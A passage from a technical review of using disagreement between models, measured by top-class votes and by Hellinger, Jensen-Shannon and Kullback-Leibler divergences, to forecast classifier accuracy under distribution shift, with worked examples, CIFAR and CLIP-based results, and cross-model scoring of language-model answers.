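Suppose that the true class at each input occurs with the probabilities (p + q)/2. This would be the case, for example, if one of the two models were right and each were equally likely to be that one. If the labels come from p and the model that predicts them is q, the expected log loss is

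−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ + Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ) = entropy(p) + KL(p‖q)

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) uses this step for a single pair of distributions. With two models there are four equally likely combinations, since the label can come from p or q and either model can predict it. When the label comes from the same distribution that predicts it, the Kullback-Leibler term is zero. The average over the four combinations is

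expected log loss = ½ [entropy(p) + entropy(q)] + ¼ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

The first term is the models' average entropy, and the second is half their Kullback-Leibler disagreement. For A and C, the expected log loss is 1.22, of which 0.60 comes from entropy and 0.62 from disagreement. For A and B, it is 0.157, of which only about 2 percent comes from disagreement.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the general version for any number of models. For M equally likely models, it is

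expected log loss = average entropy + (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ)

The double sum pairs each model with itself as well as with the others, so only half the disagreement counts when there are two models. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) averages over distinct pairs instead. Multiplying that average by (M − 1)/M, which is 0.5 for two models and 0.9 for ten, gives the average in the formula.

In the extreme case, two models both give C's output, (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), on every photograph. All three divergences between them are zero, and so is their top-class disagreement. If the labels follow these probabilities, each model is wrong on 60 percent of the photographs and has an average log loss of 1.09, all of it entropy. The top-class equality doesn't apply here because it requires calibrated votes, and all the votes go to ship when only 40 percent of the photographs show a ship.

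Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, trained groups of five networks to fill in hidden pieces of English text or DNA, choosing among 4,096 possible pieces. Measured by the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the DNA networks' outputs were about as close to each other as the text networks' outputs were. But the text networks were highly confident, whereas the DNA networks spread their probability over many pieces. When the researchers kept only the most probable pieces in each output, the distance between the DNA networks grew and the distance between the text networks barely changed. The DNA networks' full outputs had been close because they were all spread out, not because they gave the same pieces the highest probability.

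### Total and epistemic uncertainty

The two parts of the expected log loss correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with the right model, because the input doesn't determine the class. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is right, and more training data could reduce it. The usual estimates are average entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement between models for epistemic uncertainty, and their sum is the total uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that this division is a convention. For instance, a blurred photograph may be ambiguous to a model that has only the pixels, but not to one that also has the camera's location.

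A second decomposition starts from the average prediction, p̄:

entropy(p̄) = average entropy + average of KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

For two models, the last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *probly* (2026), which describes software for uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses this version for its ensembles. If the labels follow p̄, the left-hand side is the expected log loss from predicting with p̄ instead of with a single model. For A and C, this loss is 0.83, of which 0.60 is entropy and 0.23 is disagreement. Averaging the two models would lower the expected log loss from 1.22 to 0.83, but both losses include the 0.60 of entropy that disagreement omits.

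In an appendix to their critique of the top-class theorem, Kirsch and Gal use this second decomposition to explain why disagreement can equal error for top classes. A model that outputs only its top class has zero entropy, so the average entropy is zero and disagreement equals the total uncertainty. When the models output full probabilities, disagreement is only a lower bound on the total.

They also give a version closer to error rates, which replaces −ln p with 1 − p. The ensemble's predicted error, calculated with p̄ in place of the vote shares, is 1 − Σ p̄ₖ², which splits into

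1 − Σ p̄ₖ² = average of (1 − Σ pₖ²) + Σ variance of pₖ between models

For A and C this is 0.476 = 0.350 + 0.126, so only about a quarter of the predicted error comes from disagreement. Reducing A and C to their top classes would discard the uncertainty behind the other 0.350, not convert it into disagreement, because the top class is ship for both models and the predicted error computed from the top classes is zero.

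Hülskamp and colleagues apply an identity that drops the assumption about the labels. For any true class probabilities t,

average log loss = entropy(t) + KL(t‖p̄) + gain from averaging

The gain is how much lower p̄'s log loss is than the models' average log loss. It is zero if the models agree, and disagreement between them reflects only this term. The middle term is the error the models share. If two models both give A's output for a photograph of an airplane, each has a log loss of 4.61, all of it shared error.

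Human labels can check the entropy term because they can show which images are ambiguous. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight networks with the labels that about 50 people gave each CIFAR-10 test image. On 50.4 percent of the images, all eight networks predicted the same class but the people disagreed. That share overstates the ambiguity, since a single stray vote counts as disagreement, but finer measures also matched poorly. A single network's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.55 with human disagreement, and comparing the networks with each other, including by Jensen-Shannon divergence, improved on this only modestly.

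The omitted entropy can matter a great deal for finding individual mistakes. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 two-class models and sent the most suspicious 10 percent of cases to a reviewer. In all 40 settings, ranking the cases by Jensen-Shannon divergence found a smaller share of the ensemble's errors than ranking them by the entropy of p̄, with gaps of 13 to 65 percentage points. In their simulation, part of the uncertainty about each case is common to all the models, which makes disagreement less informative.

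### Forecasting from a line without equality

A fitted line can give good forecasts even when disagreement doesn't equal error, provided the two change in the same way from source to target. Yu and colleagues found in ODP-Bench that top-class agreement can rank models well even without the calibration that would make disagreement equal error. Calibration was much worse on cell images from new laboratory batches than on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. Yet the forecast and true rankings correlated more strongly on the cell images, at 0.979 against 0.926.

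For the log loss, the two-model formula shows what has to carry over. Let d be the Kullback-Leibler disagreement and e the average entropy, so that the expected log loss is e + d/2. Suppose the disagreements of many pairs lie on a line:

target d = a · source d + b

Applying the same line to the log loss gives the right forecast if

target e = a · source e + b/2

The entropies must therefore follow a line with the same slope and half the intercept. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.1, and a pair of models has an entropy of 0.10 and a disagreement of 0.10 on clear photographs. Its log loss there is 0.10 + 0.10/2 = 0.15, so the forecast log loss in fog is 2 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.40. The disagreement in fog is 0.30, which contributes 0.15, so the forecast is right if the entropy rises to 0.25. If fog makes both models' predictions less certain in the same way and the entropy rises to 0.60, the log loss is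 0.75, nearly twice the forecast.

The forecaster can detect a mismatch of this kind by computing the entropies on both datasets, which requires no labels. However, the log-loss formula assumes that the labels follow the models' average prediction. Confident mistakes that both models share violate this assumption, and they can leave both entropy and disagreement low.

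## The CIFAR test of three divergences

Experiments are needed to find out whether disagreement and error change together on real shifts, since this can't be derived algebraically. Schirmer and colleagues ran the main experiment on this for divergences, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. They used 19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 19 of the same designs trained on CIFAR-100. The designs come from five families and have 0.3 to 27 million parameters. The networks' accuracy on clean test images ranged from 90.1 to 95.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 67.8 to 77.2 percent on CIFAR-100.

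Nineteen networks form 171 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured top-class disagreement and the Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler disagreements on clean images and on images with 18 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, which gave 90 shifted datasets for each collection. They then applied ALine-D once with each measure. ALine-D forecasts target error from the line relating disagreement on source data to disagreement on target data.

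On foggy CIFAR-10 images, the points lay closer to a straight line for all three divergences than for the top class, both for disagreement between pairs of networks and for the errors of single networks. Schirmer and colleagues reasoned that a line could be fitted more accurately to these points and so might give better forecasts.

### The 22 shifts with strong lines

ALine-D relies on a strong linear relation between source and target disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues therefore list forecasting errors only for shifts where R squared exceeded 0.95 for all four measures. Ten corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and twelve of CIFAR-100 met this condition. The table gives the number of shifts on which each measure had the lowest mean absolute percentage error, and the average of the listed errors.

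| | Top class | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: lowest error | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10: average error | 2.01% | 1.04% | 1.59% | 2.26% |
| CIFAR-100: lowest error | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100: average error | 1.12% | 1.40% | 1.44% | 2.66% |

Hellinger disagreement had the lowest error on 17 of the 22 shifts and top-class disagreement on the other five. On CIFAR-100, Hellinger disagreement beat top-class disagreement more often than it lost, but its average error was higher. Its largest win was by 0.46 points and its largest loss by 2.33. Schirmer and colleagues found this surprising, since one might expect the full distribution to add more to the top class when there are 100 classes than when there are ten.

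The five losses are related to the severity of the corruption. For all four CIFAR-100 corruptions that met the condition at more than one severity level, Hellinger did better at the lowest level listed and the top class did better at the highest.

| CIFAR-100 corruption and severity | Top class | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 0.63% | 0.17% |
| Brightness 2 | 0.73% | 0.41% |
| Brightness 3 | 0.80% | 1.06% |
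| Brightness 4 | 0.94% | 2.10% |
| Defocus blur 1 | 0.74% | 0.46% |
| Defocus blur 2 | 1.47% | 2.36% |
| Fog 1 | 0.86% | 0.50% |
| Fog 2 | 1.29% | 2.01% |
| Colour saturation 3 | 1.49% | 1.28% |
| Colour saturation 4 | 2.37% | 4.70% |

From the first brightness level to the fourth, the Hellinger error grew about twelvefold and the top-class error grew by half. On CIFAR-10, Hellinger still had the lowest error at all four levels, but its error roughly tripled, from 0.39 to 1.26 percent, while the top-class error nearly doubled.

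### The shifts left out

The 22 shifts are about an eighth of the 180 that the researchers tested, and most are mild. Eleven are at the lowest severity level and none are at the highest. The 22 include changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, along with light fog and two kinds of blur, but no added noise.

A forecaster could apply the same selection rule, because computing R squared for disagreement requires no labels. The 22 results are therefore a fair guide to shifts that meet the rule. But forecasts matter most on the shifts that damage accuracy most, and few of those meet it. The results also omit the simplest forecast, that the error stays at its source level, which might do well on shifts this mild.

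Schirmer and colleagues report the median error over all corruptions of CIFAR-10, regardless of R squared. The next table shows this median next to the median for the ten selected shifts.

| | Top class | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten selected shifts | 1.96% | 0.76% | 1.11% | 1.49% |
| All corruptions | 8.05% | 10.15% | 16.61% | 19.62% |

The top class has the highest median on the selected shifts and the lowest over all corruptions. Its median is about four times as large over all corruptions as on the selected shifts, while the medians of the three divergences are 13 to 15 times as large.

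Other methods have also done worse on larger shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that forecasts made without target labels usually overestimate accuracy, and do so by more as accuracy falls. Yu and colleagues tested a method that checks whether a model's prediction stays the same when an image is slightly altered. It ranked models less accurately as they corrupted ImageNet images more severely.

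### What the percentages measure

Schirmer and colleagues pair each kind of disagreement with its own error, so the Hellinger column probably contains forecasts of the Hellinger error, not of the error rate or accuracy.

The arithmetic of ALine-D supports this reading. Without the probit transform, its equation for two networks is

average target error = target disagreement + a · (average source error − source disagreement)

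where a is the slope of the disagreement line. Suppose two networks have an average Hellinger error of 0.15 on clear photographs, a Hellinger disagreement of 0.12 there and 0.20 in fog, and a slope of 1.5. The forecast is 0.20 + 1.5 × (0.15 − 0.12) = 0.245, which is a Hellinger error. Putting error rates into the same equation would add a rate of mistakes to a distance between probabilities. Such a mixture would be unlikely to produce percentage errors below 1, as the Hellinger column does on 11 shifts.

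If each column forecasts a different quantity, the percentages are not a comparison of accuracy forecasts. For example, suppose an invented network gives the true class a probability of 0.98 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. A forecaster predicts these probabilities correctly but slightly underestimates how many answers are wrong. The table shows the score for this mistake under each of the four errors.

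| | True error rate | Forecast error rate | Top class | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 7% | 6% | 14.3% | 5.3% | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Dense fog | 42% | 36% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 13.9% | 14.1% |

In light fog, the Hellinger score is about a third of the top-class score, although the forecaster made one mistake, not two. The difference comes from the right answers, each of which has a Hellinger error of 0.10 because of the missing 2 percent of probability. Together they make up more than half of the average Hellinger error, and the forecaster got this part right, which lowers the percentage. The right answers contribute only 12 percent of the Jensen-Shannon error and 6 percent of the Kullback-Leibler error.

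Differences in scale could therefore account for all of Hellinger's lead on CIFAR-10, where its average percentage error was about half that of the top class. They could also explain why its lead shrank on harder shifts, where wrong answers dominate the average and the dilution weakens. In this example, though, Hellinger's percentage is never higher than the top class's, so scale alone does not explain why Hellinger lost on the harder CIFAR-100 shifts. Real networks have more than two levels of confidence, and the size of the effect depends on how their probabilities are spread.

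The same doubt applies to the medians over all corruptions, where the top class had the lowest percentage error, because that comparison also involves four different quantities. The ordering changes with the scale of the error, so it is weak evidence for either side.

It is also unclear how many percentage points the top-class percentages represent. Schirmer and colleagues say they forecast test error. If they divided by the error rate, the 1.14 percent forecasting error for the lightest brightness shift on CIFAR-10 would be less than about a tenth of a percentage point, because these networks misclassify only 5 to 10 percent of clean images. Improving on an error that small would hardly matter in practice. If they divided by accuracy, the error would be about one point.

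Baek and colleagues' version of ALine-D uses the probit transform, which accepts only values between 0 and 1, but Kullback-Leibler values can exceed 1. Schirmer and colleagues do not say whether they transformed the values in the Kullback-Leibler column or how they treated any above 1.

### From a divergence error to accuracy

A forecaster could convert a forecast Hellinger error into an accuracy by fitting a curve to Hellinger error and accuracy on labelled source data, then reading off the accuracy at the forecast error. This assumes that the relation between Hellinger error and accuracy stays the same under the shift.

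The invented network shows how this can fail. If it is right on 94 percent of clear photographs, its Hellinger error is 0.15. Two different kinds of fog could raise this to 0.27:

- The network becomes less certain. It gives the true class a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.98 on the photographs it gets right, but makes no new mistakes. Its accuracy is still 94 percent.
- The network stays just as certain but makes more mistakes. Its accuracy falls to 80 percent.

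Even a perfect forecast of the Hellinger error would not distinguish these cases. Fitting the curve on labelled corrupted images could help if they resembled the new fog, but the same requirement limits scores such as the nuclear norm. Without such images, the forecaster would have to guess how much of the increase came from lower confidence and how much from wrong predictions.

Top-class disagreement doesn't need this conversion, because its error is already 1 minus accuracy. To compare the four measures fairly, an experimenter could convert every forecast to an accuracy and score each in percentage points on the same shifts. Schirmer and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

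### CLIP as the second model

Besides comparing the 19 networks with one another, Schirmer and colleagues compared each with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. They added a linear classification layer to CLIP's image features and trained it for ten passes over clean images. This raised CLIP's accuracy from 88.8 to 94.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 61.7 to 79.3 percent on CIFAR-100. CLIP may have seen images resembling the corrupted ones during pretraining, so its mistakes might differ from those of the smaller networks.

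The researchers used ALine-S in these tests. ALine-D gave poor forecasts, because the disagreement with CLIP was far from the networks' errors.

R squared exceeded 0.95 for all measures on 17 shifts, all among the earlier 22. The table compares the two sets of results on these 17 shifts.

| | Top class | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of the 19 networks, ALine-D: lowest error | 2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
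| Pairs of the 19 networks, ALine-D: average error | 1.50% | 1.02% | 1.25% | 2.11% |
| Each network with CLIP, ALine-S: lowest error | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Each network with CLIP, ALine-S: average error | 1.93% | 2.99% | 2.15% | 3.54% |

(The paper's text gives Jensen-Shannon and the top class seven wins each, but its printed results give eight and six.)

Hellinger's wins fell from 15 to two. For the lightest defocus blur on CIFAR-10, its error rose from 0.58 to 6.44 percent, while the top-class error rose only from 1.63 to 1.95 percent. The top class also had the lowest average error with CLIP, because Jensen-Shannon lost by larger margins than it won by. For the strongest saturation change on CIFAR-100, the top class had an error of 1.29 percent, compared with 5.38 percent for Jensen-Shannon and 15.44 percent for Kullback-Leibler.

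The second model and the procedure changed together, so these results do not isolate the effect of CLIP. But they mean that Hellinger's lead among the 19 networks can't be treated as a general property of the measure, even on the same mild shifts. Every measure had a higher average error than before, so a more broadly trained second model did not improve the forecasts here.

### Calibration and the strength of the lines

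Divergences depend on all of a model's probabilities, so poor calibration might harm them more than it harms measures that use only the top class. Schirmer and colleagues considered this a possible reason for the divergences' higher median errors. For each corrupted dataset, they averaged the class-aggregated calibration error of the 19 networks and compared this average with each measure's R squared, fitting a cubic curve to show the trend.

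The linear fits for all four measures weakened as calibration worsened. The top-class fits were generally no more robust than the divergence fits, which counts against the suggested explanation. The exception was Hellinger disagreement on CIFAR-100, whose R squared fell faster as calibration error rose, which might be connected with its losses on that dataset.

The finding is a correlation across corruptions, so severe corruption could damage both calibration and the linear relation without either causing the other. Yu and colleagues found that agreement ranked models well on cell images despite poor calibration, which is another reason for caution. However, a good ranking does not require the points to lie on a straight line. The calibration error in this experiment also describes individual networks, whereas the theorem that equates disagreement with error concerns the votes of a whole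 ensemble.

### Detecting the corruption

Schirmer and colleagues then tested how well the same measures separate corrupted images from clean ones. They expected the divergences to do well, because a shift that disturbs models in random ways should affect every probability, not only the highest. They compared the divergences with confidence and with the largest class score before the softmax. The table gives ROC-AUC in percent, averaged over the corruptions. Guessing would score 50.

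| | Largest score | Confidence | Top class | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severity 1 | 60.10 | 60.28 | 58.15 | 60.47 | 60.33 | 60.46 |
| CIFAR-10, severity 5 | 82.60 | 82.89 | 79.47 | 83.52 | 83.26 | 83.34 |
| CIFAR-100, severity 1 | 61.09 | 60.74 | 60.24 | 61.49 | 61.45 | 61.80 |
| CIFAR-100, severity 5 | 78.15 | 77.50 | 77.22 | 79.59 | 79.73 | 80.10 |

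Kullback-Leibler disagreement was best on CIFAR-100 at every severity. On CIFAR-10, Hellinger was best at four of the five severities, usually by a few hundredths of a point. The advantage over simpler signals was small. On CIFAR-10, Hellinger never beat confidence, which requires only one network, by more than 0.63 points. On CIFAR-100, Kullback-Leibler was 0.7 to 2.0 points ahead of the largest score.

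Top-class disagreement came last at every severity on both collections. It misses any change in the probabilities that leaves the top class the same.

Kullback-Leibler disagreement detected corruption well, but its forecasts had the highest percentage errors. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that it captures information about the shift that doesn't help estimate error. This is plausible, because it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities that don't affect the top class. But it was also used to forecast log loss, which a few confident mistakes can dominate, so its poor result may be partly because log loss is harder to forecast.

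Bernardino and Aparicio show mathematically how performance at detecting a shift can differ from performance at finding mistakes. In their model of a two-class ensemble, each network's score for a case is the sum of the correct signal, an ambiguity that all the networks share, and noise private to that network. The private noise has standard deviation τ₀ on ordinary cases and a larger one, τ₁, on shifted cases. The ensemble classifies by the average score.

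Adding networks makes the two kinds of case easier to distinguish by how widely the scores spread. With M networks, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of this spread on shifted and ordinary cases is

(M − 1)/2 · (θ − 1 − ln θ), where θ = τ₁²/τ₀²

But private noise also cancels out in the average score as M grows. For cases with the same average score, the chance of a mistake can differ between shifted and ordinary cases by at most

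0.23 · (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the shared ambiguity. With τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, going from 3 to 30 networks raises the first quantity from 5.8 to 84 and lowers the second from 22 percentage points to 2.2. The ensemble becomes much better evidence that a case is shifted, while that knowledge says less and less about whether the answer is wrong.

Their simulations, in which the ensemble averages probabilities instead of scores, fit this account. When private noise was six times as large on shifted cases, Jensen-Shannon divergence was worse than entropy at finding errors by 13 points with 3 networks and by 57 points with 50. These results concern finding individual mistakes among simulated cases, so they do not directly explain the CIFAR forecasts, which are averages over whole datasets.

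### Divergence between copies of one image

A forecaster with only one network can still compute a divergence by altering the image instead of the model. Lee (2026) tested this in *Beyond Top-1* with a ResNet50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The network classified six versions of each image: original, mirrored, rotated, colour-altered, blurred and heavily JPEG-compressed. Each image's score is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over the 15 pairs of outputs.

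The network was right on 94 percent of the 27,783 images with a divergence below 0.03, and on 57 percent of the 10,936 with a divergence of at least 0.15. But entropy was better at identifying individual mistakes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.866 compared with 0.797 for the divergence.

The gap was wider on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many flagged answers are wrong. The divergence scored 0.421 and entropy 0.628, while flagging at random would score 0.199, the network's error rate. Many answers changed under alteration but were still right, as the 57 percent accuracy in the highest group also implies.

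The network also made stable mistakes. It misclassified about 1,580 of the images with a divergence below 0.03, roughly a sixth of all its errors. *Beyond Top-1* reports that confident mistakes often had a low divergence. All six outputs come from the same weights, so a wrong association the network has learned can persist under every alteration.

Combining the divergence with confidence worked slightly better than confidence alone. Lee ranked the images from most to least reliable by each score and averaged the network's error rate as it answered more of them in that order. This average was 0.0686 for the divergence and 0.0512 for confidence (lower is better). A score that gave the divergence a weight of 0.3 and confidence a weight of 0.7 reached 0.0498.

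These images were not shifted, and Lee tested the detection of single errors, not forecasts of accuracy over a dataset. The study therefore does not contradict the CIFAR results, but it does make it less likely that comparing full distributions, which takes six runs of the network for each image, is better in general than using a single model's own uncertainty.

### Larger datasets

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether disagreement measured by a divergence can forecast accuracy on ImageNet or natural shifts. The larger studies since 2023 that use agreement between models compare only the models' predicted classes. Yu and colleagues' ODP-Bench includes top-class agreement but none of the three divergences. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* defines agreement between classifiers by their predicted labels.

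In ODP-Bench, the rank correlation between forecast and true accuracy, averaged over ten methods, was higher on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on any of the other 27 datasets. For top-class agreement, the correlation was 0.991 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.971 on corrupted CIFAR-100, but 0.740 on corrupted images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet and 0.422 on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Schirmer and colleagues therefore tested on data where many kinds of forecast tend to work. It is unknown whether forecasts from the divergences would worsen more than those from the top class on harder data, though the medians on CIFAR-10 give some reason to expect it.

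The closest later comparison, *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (2024), uses full outputs differently. It proposes SoftmaxCorr, which compares a matrix computed from a classifier's softmax outputs with a reference matrix. The reference matrix is zero except on the diagonal, which holds class proportions estimated by a model trained on images and text. SoftmaxCorr consistently ranked classifiers more accurately than their disagreement with that same model did. Disagreement depends heavily on that model's accuracy, whereas SoftmaxCorr uses the model only to estimate the proportions. SoftmaxCorr still worked with a less accurate model on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects from unusual angles.

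## Using a stronger or different model as the reference

Networks trained in similar ways can make the same confident mistakes, and comparing their top classes or measuring the divergence between their outputs does not reveal these shared mistakes. A forecaster can instead compare the classifier with a reference model that is probably more accurate or makes different mistakes, and use the reference's predictions in place of the missing labels.

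### How the reference's mistakes affect the forecast

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 foggy photographs into ships and airplanes and gets 20 wrong. The reference also gets 20 wrong, and the two models' mistakes are independent.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 64 | 16 |
| Classifier wrong | 16 | 4 |

With two classes, the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on 32 photographs. A forecaster who treats every disagreement as a classifier error misses the 4 shared mistakes and adds the 16 photographs that only the reference got wrong. With more classes, two wrong answers can also differ, and these disagreements are real classifier errors. For any number of classes,

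error rate − disagreement = share with the same wrong answer − share that only the reference gets wrong

The next table varies the reference. The classifier is wrong on 20 of the 100 photographs in every row.

| Reference | Both right | Only reference wrong | Only classifier wrong | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 95% accurate, independent mistakes | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 23 |
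| 80% accurate, independent mistakes | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 80% accurate, half its mistakes shared | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% accurate, all its mistakes shared | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

An equally accurate reference gives the right forecast only if it shares half its mistakes with the classifier, so complete independence is not ideal. A more accurate reference is safer. Both terms on the right-hand side of the formula are parts of the reference's error rate, so the forecast can't be off by more than that rate. But the forecaster usually doesn't know the reference's error rate on the target data either.

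Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If the two error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between the models' errors is ρ, then

share both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

In their example, the two models have error rates of 10 and 5 percent. If the models' errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 percent of cases, and with two classes they disagree on 14 percent. If the weaker model is wrong wherever the stronger one is, both are wrong on 5 percent of cases, the maximum possible, and with two classes they disagree on only 5 percent. The weaker model's error rate is 10 percent in both cases.

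### Adding CLIP to a confidence forecast

CLIP, the network pretrained on images and captions, can classify images without further training by comparing each image with a short text for each class. It did not improve the forecasts when it served as the second model in the CIFAR experiment. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* blends its output with the classifier's own to make a substitute for the label. The method, called FRAP, has four steps:

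1. Rescale CLIP's outputs. Its raw similarity scores are so close together that the softmax gives every class almost the same probability. FRAP divides the scores by the temperature that minimises the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between CLIP's outputs and the classifier's on the target images.
2. Average the two outputs for each image, giving more weight to the more confident one.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability, and add up the products to get a score.
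4. Turn the scores into a forecast error rate with a threshold set on source data, as average thresholded confidence does.

With p for the classifier's output and r for CLIP's rescaled output,

w = max p / (max p + max r)

score = Σₖ pₖ · [w pₖ + (1 − w) rₖ]

If the term in square brackets were the true label, the score would be the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.

Suppose the threshold is 0.68 and the classifier gives ship a probability of 0.90 and airplane 0.10. If CLIP gives ship 0.70, the score is 0.75 and FRAP counts the answer as right. If CLIP gives ship 0.30, the score is 0.61 and FRAP counts the answer as wrong. If the classifier's probability for ship then rises to 0.99, the score is 0.70 and FRAP counts the answer as right, even though CLIP still gives airplane the higher probability. The classifier's output is part of the reference, so its overconfidence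 can still make the forecast too high.

The researchers tested FRAP on 18 groups of target data from ten image collections. These included corrupted images, digits from other sources, newly collected photographs, sketches, and satellite images from new places and times. Four groups contained class subtypes that were missing from training. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for some of the groups and the average over all 18.

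| Target data | Thresholded confidence | Optimal transport with threshold | Disagreement of two networks trained alike | CLIP's answers as labels | FRAP with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from other sources | 10.27 | 13.81 | 25.05 | 24.98 | 12.42 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 12.00 | 11.96 | 7.04 | 5.00 | 2.14 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 14.11 | 9.56 | 8.62 | 10.49 | 3.24 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 19.48 | 13.66 | 16.94 | 9.51 | 11.42 |
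| ImageNet, corrupted | 2.57 | 2.14 | 7.73 | 7.08 | 4.76 |
| Satellite images | 2.60 | 8.76 | 6.04 | 40.86 | 3.42 |
| New subtypes of 26 kinds of object | 9.70 | 5.83 | 21.65 | 0.85 | 6.66 |
| Average of all 18 groups | 8.45 | 6.72 | 14.87 | 10.32 | 6.53 |

FRAP had the lowest average error, but its lead over optimal transport comes entirely from the four CIFAR groups. On the other 14 groups, optimal transport has an average error of 5.2 points and FRAP 6.9.

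The "natural shift" group for CIFAR-100 is the standard test set, which is not shifted. Thresholded confidence should predict accuracy almost exactly there if its threshold was set on similar images, but its error was 12.65 points, against 4.00 for FRAP. Perhaps the labelled images used to set the threshold had also been used in training, which would make the source error rate too low. If so, the CIFAR results exaggerate FRAP's advantage.

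Using CLIP's answers directly as labels worked very well on the new subtypes but failed on the satellite images. A forecast based on disagreement with a reference model can't be off by more than the reference's error rate, so CLIP must have misclassified at least about 41 percent of the satellite images. Blending the classifier's output with CLIP's prevented most of the forecast error.

The researchers also replaced CLIP's outputs with random probabilities. The average error rose only to 8.10 points, still lower than that of thresholded confidence. Without the threshold, the error with CLIP was 10.04 points. Much of FRAP's accuracy must therefore come from the classifier's own confidence and the threshold. Random probabilities gave a lower error than CLIP on 10 of the 18 groups, including the satellite images and all the ImageNet ones. CLIP helped on the four CIFAR groups and the four with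 new subtypes. Its pretraining data may have included many of those subtypes.

The Jensen-Shannon step, which fits the temperature, contributed little. With CLIP as the reference, it reduced the average error from 6.61 points, at a fixed temperature of 0.01, to 6.53. With SigLIP, a similar network, it raised the error from 5.65 to 7.32. The researchers argue that the step is still worthwhile for references with badly scaled outputs. They leave open how to choose a reference for a new dataset.

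### Scoring one language model's answer with another

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a predictive distribution over every token in its vocabulary, much as a classifier does over classes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses these distributions to check answers. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the question and answer without generating any text. The paper computes two scores from the second model's probabilities.

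Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable the answer is to the second model. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives the token at position t a probability of qₜ,

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln qₜ)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, or cross-entropy, with the first model's tokens in place of true labels. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10.

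Cross-model entropy is the average entropy of the second model's distributions at the same positions:

cross-model entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) ln qₜ(v)

where v runs over all possible tokens. It measures the second model's uncertainty at each position, whichever token the first model chose there. If the second model had written the answer itself by sampling from its own probabilities, its expected log loss would equal its expected entropy.

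The scores can differ sharply. Suppose the first model is asked when the United States entered the Second World War and answers 1942, which we treat as one token. If the second model gives 0.98 to 1941 and 0.01 each to 1942 and 1940, the perplexity is 100 but the entropy is only 0.11. If it divides its probability evenly among ten years, including 1942, the perplexity is 10 and the entropy is 2.30, whichever of those years the first model answers.

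Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. The questions came from MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia, with or without a passage to consult) and GSM8K (mathematics word problems). The table gives the ROC-AUC for detecting the first model's wrong answers, averaged over pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 points.

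| | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Whether the two models' answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.719 | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.774 | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 |

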